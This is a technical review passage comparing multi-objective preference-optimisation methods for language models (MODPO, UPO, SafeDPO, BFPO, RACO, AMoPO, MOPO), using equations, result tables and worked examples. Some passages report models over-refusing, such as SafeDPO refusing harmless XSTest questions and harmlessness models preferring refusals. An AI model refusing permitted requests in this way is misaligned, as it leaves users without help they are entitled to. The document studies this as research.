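An implicit reward saves the developer from training a separate reward model, but it may be less reliable. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward consistently ranked responses less accurately than an explicit reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by training both kinds of model from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), using the same data and loss.

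| Training data and test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| General chat: new responses of the same kind | 75% | 65% |
| General chat: paraphrased or translated responses | 67% | 60% |
| General chat: mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics: new responses of the same kind | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics: similar problems, different wording | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics: chat and code | 51% | 52% |

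The explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which reflects meaning, while the implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens. Razin and colleagues show that a training step which raises the implicit reward of one response can lower that of a paraphrase. In a controlled test, they trained models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The implicit rewards ranked all of the original responses correctly but only about 2% of the paraphrased ones, while the explicit models made no mistakes on either.

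Implicit rewards did better, however, when a model trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. But a developer with separate datasets for safety and helpfulness usually needs the safety model to judge new responses with unfamiliar wording, and implicit rewards were weak at this. Zhou and colleagues found no clear difference between the two forms, but their comparison could not have shown this weakness because the harmlessness model scored the same responses it had trained on.

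### Correcting the scale

There are several remedies for a badly scaled auxiliary reward. The evidence for them comes from reward models, reinforcement learning and related methods, and there seem to be no published tests of them on MODPO itself.

One correction is to rescale the auxiliary reward using held-out pairs labelled for the auxiliary objective. The developer chooses a single temperature, $t$, so that $\sigma(\Delta r_\phi/t)$ predicts the labels as well as possible. If the reward model gives responses an 88% chance of being preferred, but annotators prefer them only 73% of the time, $t$ is 2 and the developer halves the scores. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a separate temperature for each group of annotators with similar values.

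This puts the reward in units of annotator agreement, with the drawbacks already described. It also adjusts only one side of the trade-off. For the other side, the developer could train a small reward model on the labelled pairs, only to measure how large its reward differences are, and use those differences to choose the weights.

A developer can normalise the margin without new labels by dividing the auxiliary reward by its standard deviation or range over the whole dataset. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) divided by the range on BeaverTails and got Pareto fronts close to those of its own method, which scores each response relative to the rest of its batch. This result is weak evidence about scale, because a scale error mostly leaves the front unchanged. Dividing by the range also requires knowing the range in advance.

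The details of normalisation matter:

- Dividing by one fixed number keeps the margin a difference between two rewards, so MODPO's Proposition 1 still applies. Dividing by the spread of each batch does not, since the same pair would get different margins in different batches.
- The weights have to come after normalisation. *RVPO* (2026) describes a system in which essential criteria counted 1.0 and optional ones 0.3, and a later division by each criterion's standard deviation wiped out the difference.
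- If nearly all the pairs are equally safe, the spread of the safety scores is mostly noise, and dividing by it magnifies that noise.

In reinforcement learning, the distribution of rewards shifts as the policy changes, so *Quark Medical Alignment* computes the mean and standard deviation once and freezes them. MODPO doesn't have this problem because its stored responses never change.

The most direct remedy is to train several models with different nominal weights, measure how helpful and harmless each one is, and keep the best. This can undo a pure scale error completely. With $c = 2$ in the running example, a helpfulness weight of 2/3 and a β of 4/3 bring A back to 38%. Changing the weight alone gives 34%, so the sweep should cover β as well. Since $c$ might be 10 or 0.1, it is better to space the ratio of the two weights evenly on a logarithmic scale than to vary a weight in equal steps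 between 0 and 1.

Sweeping the auxiliary reward's weight requires a training run per setting, and the results must be measured independently of the auxiliary model, or its errors won't show up. Changing the weight may also have little effect. In reinforcement learning, *GDPO* (2026) reports that a policy often maximises whichever reward is easiest, regardless of the weights. In that work, making one reward depend on another worked better than giving the neglected objective a larger weight.

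### Limiting the damage from bias

Clipping stops a few extreme scores from dominating. *Quark Medical Alignment* clips each normalised reward to a fixed range around zero. In MODPO, the developer should clip each response's score instead of the margin between two responses. If margins are capped, the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C may not equal the margin of A over C, so no reward function can produce them. ODPO's logarithmic offsets have the same problem. Clipping also loses information, because two dangerous answers beyond the limit get the same score even if one is much more dangerous.

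Averaging several auxiliary models in an ensemble reduces their independent errors but leaves the errors they share. Using four models with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error, and the average overrating in the earlier calculation drops from 1.25 to about 0.3. Averaging would not have corrected the 18 harmlessness models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained. They averaged 6% on the harmless XSTest questions, so nearly all of them must have preferred refusals, and the ensemble would have too.

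A more cautious version subtracts a penalty where the models disagree. The penalized reward is still a fixed function of the response, so it is a valid auxiliary reward, but the penalty helps only if disagreement correlates with the actual error. Karmakar and colleagues tested a different measure of uncertainty, based on how concentrated each adapter's next-token predictions were. Randomly shuffling the uncertainties among the candidates worked about as well as using the real values.

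It is also unclear how much random error a policy can tolerate. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) added random noise to the rewards used by another training method. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made little difference, and results got steadily worse up to 1.0 without collapsing. However, independent noise is easier to handle than a consistent bias toward refusals, because a network can average over the noise, while the bias looks just like a real objective.

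The best protection against such biases may be to inspect the margins before training. Each margin is a fixed number for a known pair of answers, so a developer can sort the pairs by margin, have people judge the few hundred with the largest margins on the auxiliary objective, and see which kinds of answers the reward model gets wrong. RLHF doesn't allow this check in advance, because the texts that will matter most don't exist before training.

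## When the auxiliary reward disagrees with the preference label

An auxiliary reward can be well scaled and unbiased and still disagree with a preference label. If annotators prefer the more helpful of two answers and a safety model correctly scores that answer as less safe, the answers form a conflicting pair and the margin is negative. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) argue in *Unified Preference Optimization* that MODPO fails on such pairs. In their example, a user asks for the worst swear words, and the dataset's labelled winner is a rambling complaint about human stupidity. MODPO can only train the policy towards that answer, however low its auxiliary reward is.

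### The gradient on one pair

The objection rests on the gradient of MODPO's loss. The logit is $u = (\Delta\hat r_\theta - m)/w_k$, and the derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The margin and the reference model don't depend on the policy's parameters, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{m - \Delta\hat r_\theta}{w_k}\Big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

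The bracketed term in the gradient is the same as in DPO. The margin appears only inside the logistic function, which is positive, so a gradient step on this pair always raises the labelled winner's likelihood relative to the loser's.

If the auxiliary reward strongly favours the loser, $m$ is very negative and the weight on the step is close to zero. In the running example with equal weights, answer A trails B by 3 on harmlessness, so a label preferring A starts with a weight of 0.05. If A trailed by 10, the weight would start at 0.00005. Badrinath and colleagues conclude that the gradient vanishes where the conflict is worst, and that MODPO can't optimise its own objective there.

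### Labels in both directions

The formula is correct, but it describes a single label. Under the Bradley–Terry model the same pair also receives labels for B, and their weight grows as the weight on labels for A shrinks. Let $p$ be the share of labels for A, and let $u$ be the logit when A wins. Leaving out the common factor $\beta/w_k$, the net push towards A is

$$p\,\sigma(-u) - (1-p)\,\sigma(u) = p - \sigma(u)$$

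The net push is negative whenever $\sigma(u)$ exceeds $p$. In the example, $p$ is 0.88 and $\sigma(u)$ starts at 0.95, so the push starts at −0.07, towards B. It reaches zero at the optimum found earlier, where the policy gives A 38% of the time.

A stronger conflict also leaves a net push. If A trailed by 10, $\sigma(u)$ would be almost 1 and the net push would be −0.12, which is larger than before.

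But the push towards B cannot exceed the share of labels that favour B. If A's lead in helpfulness were 4 instead of 2, only 2% of labels would favour B. With a lead of 10, B would win about one comparison in 22,000, and a dataset of 8,000 such pairs would probably contain no labels for B. MODPO therefore depends most on annotators' disagreement when A's lead is large, which is when they disagree least.

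### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. If that label favors A, training keeps pushing the policy's probability of preferring A toward 100%, and no finite margin can make it stop at a lower value.

The margin slows the policy's shift toward A. If training adjusts the log-odds of A directly, in small gradient steps, MODPO needs about 32 times as many steps as plain DPO to raise the probability of A from 50% to 88% on a single label for A. Stopping early therefore limits the shift on this pair, but it leaves the probability near the reference model's 50% instead of the intended 38%.

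Opposite labels on similar pairs can bring it down to 38%. An extreme case is a network that can detect only which answer is safer, trained on pairs that all have the example's harmlessness gap. If the less safe answer wins 54% of the helpfulness labels, plain DPO produces that answer 54% of the time and MODPO 19%, even though each pair has only one label. A network that memorises individual pairs loses this benefit.

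In the synthetic BeaverTails experiment, Zhou and colleagues got good results with one noiseless label per pair and kept only the best checkpoints, which suggests that generalisation and early stopping can be enough. Training for too long is a real risk, since Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report severe overfitting in DPO safety training, though they attribute it to a different cause.

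Label smoothing would address the problem more directly by giving the opposite label a share ε of each pair's loss. The loss on a single label for A is then lowest where $\sigma(u) = 1-\varepsilon$, and ε = 0.12 gives exactly the 38% the developer wanted. The drawbacks are that it treats every labelled win as a lead of about 2, whether the true lead is 0.5 or 10, and that datasets with noisy labels already get more smoothing than they need. There seem to be no published experiments using label smoothing with MODPO.

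### How common conflicts are

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two objectives favour different responses. In BeaverTails, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on 54% of pairs. In HelpSteer, another dataset with several ratings per response, the share is 12% for three objectives and 18% for five. MODPO did well on BeaverTails, so the method can work even when the objectives conflict on most pairs.

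They then trained Alpaca-7B on equally large subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs were in conflict. MODPO's front got steadily worse on both datasets as the share rose. DPO soups have no margin but declined in the same way, so this result is weak evidence for the objection. At 90%, the soups' front was close to the untrained model. A simpler explanation is that the policy can learn to improve on both objectives from pairs without conflict, because one answer is better on both, while conflicting pairs show only how to trade one objective for the other.

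Li and colleagues' more mechanical explanation is that the two objectives' losses on a conflicting pair are exact opposites. This is not true of the logistic loss, because the gradients point in opposite directions but differ in size, and a weighted sum of the two losses has a finite minimum.

Removing the conflicting pairs also gave developers less control over the trade-off, because changing the weights moved the models over a narrower range. Li and colleagues instead add a third response that beats both originals on both objectives. They have the model draft, criticise and revise candidates, and keep a candidate only if the implicit rewards of several DPO-trained models rank it above both originals. Further DPO training then pairs the new response with each original. On BeaverTails, this raised the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the average harmlessness reward by 3.0. Other methods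 combine the objectives' gradients instead of their rewards, as *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) notes.

### Unified Preference Optimization

Badrinath and colleagues avoid pairs for the auxiliary objectives altogether. Their method, Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), keeps an ordinary preference loss without a margin and adds a second term that raises the log-probability of every stored response, winner or loser, by an amount that depends on its auxiliary reward $R$:

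$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\big(R(x,y) - V(x)\big)\Big)\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Training maximises this term. $V(x)$ is a small network's estimate of the typical auxiliary reward for the prompt, and γ sets the term's strength. A response labelled as the loser gets a large weight in this term if its auxiliary reward is high, so the term can work against the preference label.

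This also gives the loss a finite optimum after a single label. In the running example, with DPO as the preference loss, γ set to 1, and the two exponential weights scaled to sum to one, the loss after one label for A is lowest when the policy gives A 52% of the time. With labels split 88 to 12, the figure is 46%, the same as for weighted-loss DPO, which also averages probabilities. UPO therefore doesn't reach the multi-objective RLHF optimum of 38%. Badrinath and colleagues prove that a related loss reaches it, but their proof uses the KL divergence from the policy to the auxiliary optimum, while the loss they train uses the reverse direction.

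They compared UPO with other methods on five models, Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The training data combined three public preference datasets, including HH. There were two kinds of auxiliary reward:

- Readability, which is 1 for text at or below a fourth-grade reading level and falls to 0 at ninth grade.
- Safety, which is 1 minus the highest of six probabilities from a toxicity classifier, for categories such as insults and threats.

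The auxiliary reward gave safety a weight of 0.95 and readability a weight of 0.05. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with the labelled winners in the dataset. To measure violations, Badrinath and colleagues took the most unsafe tenth of the test prompts and counted how often, across the six categories, the model's answer scored worse than the labelled winner. The table shows averages over the five models.

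| Method | Win rate | Violations | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 29.4% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 0.31 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 0.32 |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 0.27 |
| UPO, added to KTO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 0.51 |

UPO's base was KTO, a preference loss that needs only single responses marked as good or bad. MODPO's results were close to plain DPO's on every measure. It had a small lead on violations, but its violation rate was slightly higher than DPO's on the most unsafe fifth of prompts (47.9% against 46.8%) and on the full test set (4.0% against 3.5%).

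### Why MODPO matched DPO

Badrinath and colleagues suggest two reasons. Fewer than 5% of the training responses were unsafe, and the labelled winner was often worse than the loser on the auxiliary rewards. It was less readable in 54% of pairs and less safe in 22%. The second reason fits their objection. But a response counted as less safe if the classifier's probability differed by as little as 0.001, so many of the safety conflicts must have been tiny.

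The size of the margins suggests another explanation. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and readability is multiplied by only 0.05. The largest possible readability difference, between a response at fourth-grade level and one at ninth, therefore gives a margin of 0.05, which changes a pair's starting weight from 0.50 to 0.51 or 0.49. Even pairing a response that the classifier scores as certainly toxic with a perfectly clean one gives a margin of 0.95 and a starting weight of 0.28 or 0.72. These figures use the gradient formula as Badrinath and colleagues print it, which leaves out the division by $w_k$. Their argument relies on vanishing weights, which need much larger margins, so the experiment hardly tested that argument. With margins this small, MODPO is nearly the same as DPO, as the table shows.

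A very low weight on the labelled objective would have enlarged the margins. The appendix mentions some tuning of MODPO's own settings but gives neither the weights nor the scale of the margin. All methods used the same learning rate and ran for one epoch. Where possible, settings came from earlier work on DPO and KTO, and these may not suit MODPO. A decisive test would multiply the margins by 10 or 20 and report the results separately for conflicting and non-conflicting pairs.

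UPO used the same small rewards as MODPO and did much better, so something else must have helped it. On LLaMA 13B, UPO built on DPO had a win rate of 45.1% and a violation rate of 27.0%, compared with 38.8% and 46.8% for MODPO, so the base loss does not explain the difference.

UPO's higher win rate more likely comes from its extra term acting as ordinary fine-tuning on the stored responses. Preference training damaged these models, since the starting model beats DPO, KTO and MODPO on all three measures in the table. On Pythia 6.9B, the typical answer from DPO or KTO was more than five times as long as the labelled winner. A term that keeps raising the probability of the stored responses would counteract this. The gain on LLaMA 13B also did not depend on the auxiliary rewards, since UPO's win rate was 47.4% when Badrinath and colleagues replaced them with random numbers and 44.4% with the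 real ones.

The same may be true of readability. UPO averaged 0.51, barely above the starting model's 0.49. When readability was the only auxiliary reward on LLaMA 13B, increasing its weight twentyfold raised the score from 0.51 to only about 0.52. The evidence for UPO is stronger on safety, where violations were well below those of the starting model, although the classifier that counted them also supplied the reward. Badrinath and colleagues did not report violations for the random reward, which would have shown how much of this improvement came from the safety scores.

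They also suggest that MODPO did better in its original experiments because its reward models were trained on annotations of the same dataset. This is plausible, and such models also produce larger score differences than a classifier that outputs probabilities.

### Swapping the labels

If a label can only push towards its winner, a developer can change the winner. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *SafeDPO*, using pairs with a helpfulness label and a mark on each response as safe or unsafe:

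- If the winner is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, the two change places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The rule follows from giving unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity, so that a safe response always beats an unsafe one. SafeDPO then subtracts an offset Δ inside the DPO loss for every pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. The factuality method of Chaduvula and colleagues works similarly.

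Kim and colleagues prove that the offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is because, when labels always favour the safe response, the loss has no finite optimum and the unsafe response's probability goes to zero with or without an offset. The same property causes trouble for MODPO, but here it is the aim. The offset changes how fast training lowers that probability. At Δ = 10, the setting in the main experiments, a mixed pair's weight starts near 1 instead of 0.5 and stays there until the gap in implicit reward approaches 10. *BSO* (2026) accordingly describes the offset as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

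One of SafeDPO's ablations comes closest to directly testing the objection to MODPO. Kim and colleagues added the same offset to DPO but kept the original helpfulness labels, without swapping. The offset is then −10 on a pair whose winner is unsafe, so the loss matches, up to scaling, MODPO's loss with an auxiliary reward of −10 for every unsafe response. All the models started from a fine-tuned Alpaca-7B and were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k. Kim and colleagues measured safety with a cost model and scaled helpfulness so that the starting model scores 0 and plain DPO on the helpfulness labels scores 10.

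| Training pairs, all with Δ = 10 | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original helpfulness labels | 51.6% | 9.2 |
| Only pairs with a safe winner | 62.1% | 8.8 |
| Pairs with a safe winner, plus the swapped pairs (SafeDPO) | 97.2% | 4.9 |

Nearly half the answers from the policy in the first row were unsafe, although in theory it should almost never give an unsafe answer, because a penalty of 10 at β = 0.1 lowers such an answer's log-odds by 100. The offset helped, since plain DPO gave 38.6% safe answers, but deleting every pair with an unsafe winner and using no offset did about as well, at 50.5%. This is expected from the gradient when each pair has one label, because a large negative margin gives a conflicting pair almost no weight, so training mostly ignores the label instead of reversing it. On this evidence, Badrinath and colleagues are right about what a strong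 margin does to a conflicting pair in ordinary training, although they are wrong about MODPO's optimum.

The second and third rows differ only in the swapped pairs, which raised the share of safe answers by 35 percentage points. At most about 19% of the pairs in this dataset could have been swapped, because only that share combines a safe response with an unsafe one.

However, swapping gives up the trade-off between objectives. In the running example, if A counts as unsafe, SafeDPO trains the policy never to give it, however mild the harm and however helpful the answer. Human judges rated 94% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 50% helpful, compared with 43% and 87% for the starting model. On the harmless questions in XSTest, SafeDPO refused fully or partly 12.4% of the time, while the other methods tested refused at most 4% of the time. It was also the only method that gave no unsafe answers to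 the dangerous questions. Raising Δ to 50 reduced helpfulness further.

A softer version of the rule would relabel each pair by a combined score. *BSO* describes one such method, C-DPO, which subtracts a multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score. If the response with the higher score is always labeled as preferred, the label again ignores the size of the difference, and in the example B's lead of only 0.5 would train the policy to give only B. Sampling the label with the Bradley–Terry probability for the difference in combined scores would restore the 38%, but it requires a reward model for helpfulness, which MODPO was meant to avoid.

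### Losses with a finite target

A squared-error loss also avoids the problem, by setting a target for the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. The gradient changes sign once the policy passes the target, so one label is enough to fix a stopping point. Regression on reward differences, described in the question-answering section, takes its targets from a reward model, while *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) takes them from safety labels. The table gives BFPO's target for the log-ratio of the more helpful response minus that of the less helpful one, in units of $1/\tau$, where τ plays the role of DPO's β.

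| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

If A is unsafe, B is safe and τ is 1, a single label for A as the more helpful answer trains the policy to give A 27% of the time. This figure is the same for any such pair because the targets don't depend on how harmful or helpful the answers are. The negative target for two unsafe answers reflects the view that detailed harmful advice is worse than useless harmful advice.

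No reward function can match all of these targets exactly. Suppose three responses, ordered from most to least helpful, are safe, unsafe and safe. The targets put the rewards of the first and third responses each 1 above the second's, which would make them equal. But the target difference between the first and third is 0.5. Minimizing the squared loss can therefore only fit the three targets approximately.

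The compromise was harmless in a toy test with four responses that, ranked from most to least helpful, were safe, unsafe, safe and unsafe. With equal starting probabilities and all pairs compared equally often, least squares gives the two safe responses about 41% and 32%, and the two unsafe ones 12% and 15%, with the more helpful unsafe response last. Zhang and colleagues found this order in their simulation, while DPO and IPO kept the order of helpfulness. However, DPO and IPO received only the helpfulness labels, so they could not have found the other order.

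The experiments on real models are more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. For DPO and IPO, they treated the safer response in each PKU-SafeRLHF pair as the preferred one.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |
| BFPO without the shift or balanced batches | 15.6 | 88.8% |

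The last row shows BFPO without two additions: a constant that shifts all the targets down, and batches with equal numbers of safety and helpfulness pairs. This version was about as safe as IPO and somewhat more helpful. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came with IPO's squared loss, which has a finite target but no safety-dependent sign.

In a second experiment, by contrast, the safety labels made a difference and the finite target did not. Zhang and colleagues took Zephyr, a chat model already trained with DPO, and trained it further on 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it. DPO raised its share of harmless answers from 63% to 74%, IPO to 73%, and BFPO to 89%. The main experiment also set τ to 0.01, so a target of 1 corresponds to a log-ratio of 100, and a policy may never get far enough for the stopping point to matter. Neither experiment included MODPO.

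## Comparisons with methods that need no auxiliary reward model

MODPO needs auxiliary rewards because its preference labels cover only one objective. If every pair has a label for every objective, as in BeaverTails, a developer can give each objective its own preference loss and do without auxiliary reward models. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do this, and their papers report better trade-offs than earlier work. But one of the two main comparisons left MODPO out, and the other may not have run it correctly.

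### Combining gradients instead of rewards

The simplest such method is weighted-loss DPO, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* introduces RACO, which uses the same losses but changes the direction of each training step. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the DPO loss on the labels for objective $i$. RACO updates the policy with

$$g = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i, \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

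Here $g_0$ is the gradient that weighted-loss DPO would use, and $c$, which is below 1, limits the size of the correction. The coefficients $p_i$ come from conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning. CAGrad picks the step within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$ that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives. RACO modifies CAGrad by clipping each $p_i$ at the developer's weight $w_i$, because the correction can otherwise favour an objective that the developer considers minor.

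The paper illustrates this with a toy problem in which the weights are 5% and 95% and the objectives have opposite labels on both prompts. CAGrad gives the first objective a coefficient of 0.69, and the correction then points partly against $g_0$. RACO reduces the coefficient to 0.05, which nearly aligns the correction with $g_0$. After one step, RACO has reduced the weighted loss from 0.46 to 0.39, compared with 0.44 for CAGrad and 0.42 for weighted-loss DPO. After 100 steps, weighted-loss DPO has the lowest weighted loss, at 0.20 compared with 0.22 for RACO, but its loss on the first objective is higher, at 2.87 compared with 2.19.

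### The same target as weighted-loss DPO

Because $c$ is below 1, the correction is always shorter than $g_0$, so the update is zero only where $g_0$ is zero. The paper proves that RACO, when trained on exact gradients, converges to critical points of the weighted loss, which are also the critical points of weighted-loss DPO.

RACO therefore also averages probabilities, whereas MODPO averages rewards. In the running example with equal weights, RACO would give answer A 46% of the time, compared with 38% for MODPO. Like weighted-loss DPO, it would hardly distinguish extreme danger from moderate danger.

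Changing the gradients also cannot resolve a conflict within a single pair. If the helpfulness label favours A and the harmlessness label favours B, the two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so any small step that improves one loss worsens the other. RACO can only exploit differences between pairs, for example by favouring steps that also help on pairs where the labels agree. Its advantage over weighted-loss DPO must come from the path the parameters take during training, which affects which solution a large network approaches and how close it is when training stops.

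### RACO's results

The summarisation experiments use about 93,000 pairs from TL;DR and two models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The baselines are weighted-loss DPO and AMoPO, another method without reward models. In the first experiment, the quality preferences come from human labels, and the shorter summary is always preferred for conciseness. When the weights were unequal, the baselines generally improved the more important objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. Across five weightings, RACO had the best Pareto front on both models.

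Because of how the scores are computed, this result can't show that RACO handled pairs with conflicting objectives better. The score for each objective is the average of $\sigma(\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x))$ over 2,000 held-out pairs. When quality and conciseness favour different summaries, as they did for 60% of the pairs in the dataset, the two scores for that pair add up to exactly 1, whatever the policy. Any improvement in the sum of the two scores must therefore come from pairs on which the objectives agree, which RACO may have learned better.

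A second experiment is more informative because it scores newly written summaries, using one public model for quality and another for faithfulness to the original post. RACO again had the better Pareto front on both Qwen and Llama, especially when the weights strongly favored one objective.

The safety experiments use BeaverTails and replace Llama with Gemma 3 4B, testing both instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen and Gemma. When scored with the public BeaverTails reward models, RACO had a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. At high harmlessness weights, it was slightly less harmless but much more helpful.

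GPT-5.1 also compared the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and between 47% and 71% when the weights were equal. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, it lost to some baselines, with a win rate as low as 43%. These percentages are all consistent with a test set of 83 prompts. With so few prompts, chance can shift a win rate by about 5 points, so many of the smaller leads are uncertain.

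One published sample shows why a whole front is better evidence than a single weighting. In it, a user plans to break the brakes on someone's bike. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the base Gemma model trained with AMoPO called this a great plan, while the RACO model told the user not to do it. The RACO answer is clearly better for most purposes, but helpfulness in BeaverTails includes helping with harmful requests, so the refusal could also mean that RACO responds less to the weights.

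The tuning may have favoured RACO too. The value of $c$ ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model family, while most other training settings were the defaults of a standard DPO library. The paper doesn't describe a comparable search for the baselines.

### RACO's criticisms of MODPO

The RACO experiments did not include MODPO with a margin. The RACO paper calls weighted-loss DPO a MODPO baseline, but Zhou and colleagues introduced it as a competitor to MODPO, and MODPO beat it in their synthetic BeaverTails test. RACO's lead over weighted-loss DPO is therefore weak evidence of how RACO would compare with MODPO.

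The paper is also wrong to claim that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weightings and doesn't let the user specify weights. MODPO trains its auxiliary reward models once, and the BeaverTails experiment used a single harmlessness model for every weighting. The weight vector appears explicitly in the loss. The developer must retrain the policy for each weighting, but this is equally true of RACO, which needed five training runs for each five-point front.

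The claim that MODPO is sensitive to conflicting gradients is more accurate. MODPO has only one loss, so it has no separate gradients to reconcile. But SafeDPO's ablation showed that a strong negative margin can make training ignore a conflicting label instead of reversing it.

The objection that reward models can distort the user's preferences is also fair. When careless annotators halve the learned differences in harmlessness, as in the earlier example, MODPO gives A 56% of the time instead of 38%. With weighted-loss DPO or RACO, the rate rises only from 46% to 53%. These methods are less sensitive to errors of scale because they average probabilities, which also makes them less sensitive to extreme danger.

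### AMoPO

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, remove the reference model as well. Their method, adaptive multi-objective preference optimization, builds a separate prompt for each objective that names the objective and includes a score for it. Its loss is a weighted sum over these prompts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \alpha_k \log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a_k(y_w) - a_k(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight of objective $k$, and $a_k(y)$ is the average log-probability that the policy assigns to the tokens of response $y$ given the prompt for that objective. SimPO bases its implicit reward on the same average. In the algorithm as printed, the same response is the winner for every objective, so the labels never conflict.

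AMoPO sets the weights automatically by default. For each objective, it calculates the mean and variance of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in the stored responses, then samples a number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. A softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The method thus favours objectives with high token probabilities, which may not be the most important objectives. The softmax tends to keep the weights close together. For example, sampled values of 0.5 and 0.7 become weights of 45% and 55%.

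Liu and colleagues report a 28.5% improvement over the best earlier methods. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a dataset with several ratings per response, and tested them mainly on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. These benchmarks measure overall answer quality, not how well a method trades one objective against another.

To compare methods over several weightings, a developer has to replace AMoPO's sampled weights with chosen ones. AMoPO's loss is then a weighted sum of preference losses, like that of weighted-loss DPO. RACO's two baselines, AMoPO and weighted-loss DPO, therefore cover only one family of methods.

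### Floors instead of weights

People rarely know what weight they want to put on safety, but they may know how much safety they require. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, use this idea in a method they call MOPO. They choose one primary objective to maximise and set a floor for each of the others. With two objectives, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[P_1] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[P_2] \ge b$$

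Here $P_i(x,y)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a comparison response to the same prompt on objective $i$, $b$ is the floor, and τ has the same role as β.

As in SPO, a multiplier brings the constraint into the objective, which gains the term $\lambda(\mathbb{E}[P_2] - b)$ with λ at zero or above. If λ is fixed, $\lambda b$ is a constant and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P_1(x,y) + \lambda P_2(x,y)}{\tau}\Big)$$

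Dividing the sum and τ by $1+\lambda$ gives an ordinary weighted sum with weights $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and a penalty of $\tau/(1+\lambda)$. The floor therefore determines the weights, because training raises λ when the policy falls below the floor and lowers it towards zero when the policy is well above.

The same thing happens if the objectives are rewards. In the running example, let B's harmlessness be 0 and A's be −3, and suppose the developer maximises helpfulness with a floor on average harmlessness. The table shows the effect of different floors with β = 1.

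| Floor on average harmlessness | λ | Implied weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | How often the policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.7 | 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 88% |
| −1.5 | 0.67 | 0.60, 0.40 | 50% |
| −0.6 | 1.13 | 0.47, 0.53 | 20% |
| −0.15 | 1.65 | 0.38, 0.62 | 5% |

The first floor has no effect, because the most helpful policy already meets it.

A floor can also correct for a wrongly scaled reward. If the developer defines the floor by a measured outcome, such as at most 20% unsafe answers, and the harmlessness reward is twice as large as it should be, then λ comes out half as large. A fixed weight can't adjust like this, which may partly explain why the adjustable weight in *Safe RLHF* did better than seven fixed ones. But a floor on an average still allows a policy to be very safe on most prompts and dangerous on a few.

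If the policy can be any distribution, floors and weights lead to the same set of policies, though this may not hold for a limited network. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that floors can reach parts of the Pareto front that a weighted sum misses. In their toy example, a constrained solver picks a single best response for each input, and a weighted sum can miss some of these choices. But a language model can mix responses, and some mixture always does at least as well, on average, as the choices that a weighted sum misses. Their proof also pairs the constrained problem with a multiplier.

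Because MOPO uses win probabilities, it has the same drawback as weighted-loss DPO. If the comparison responses are half A and half B, A's chance of winning on harmlessness is 45 percentage points below B's when A trails B by 3, and the gap grows to only 50 points when A trails by 10.

### How MOPO sets its floors in practice

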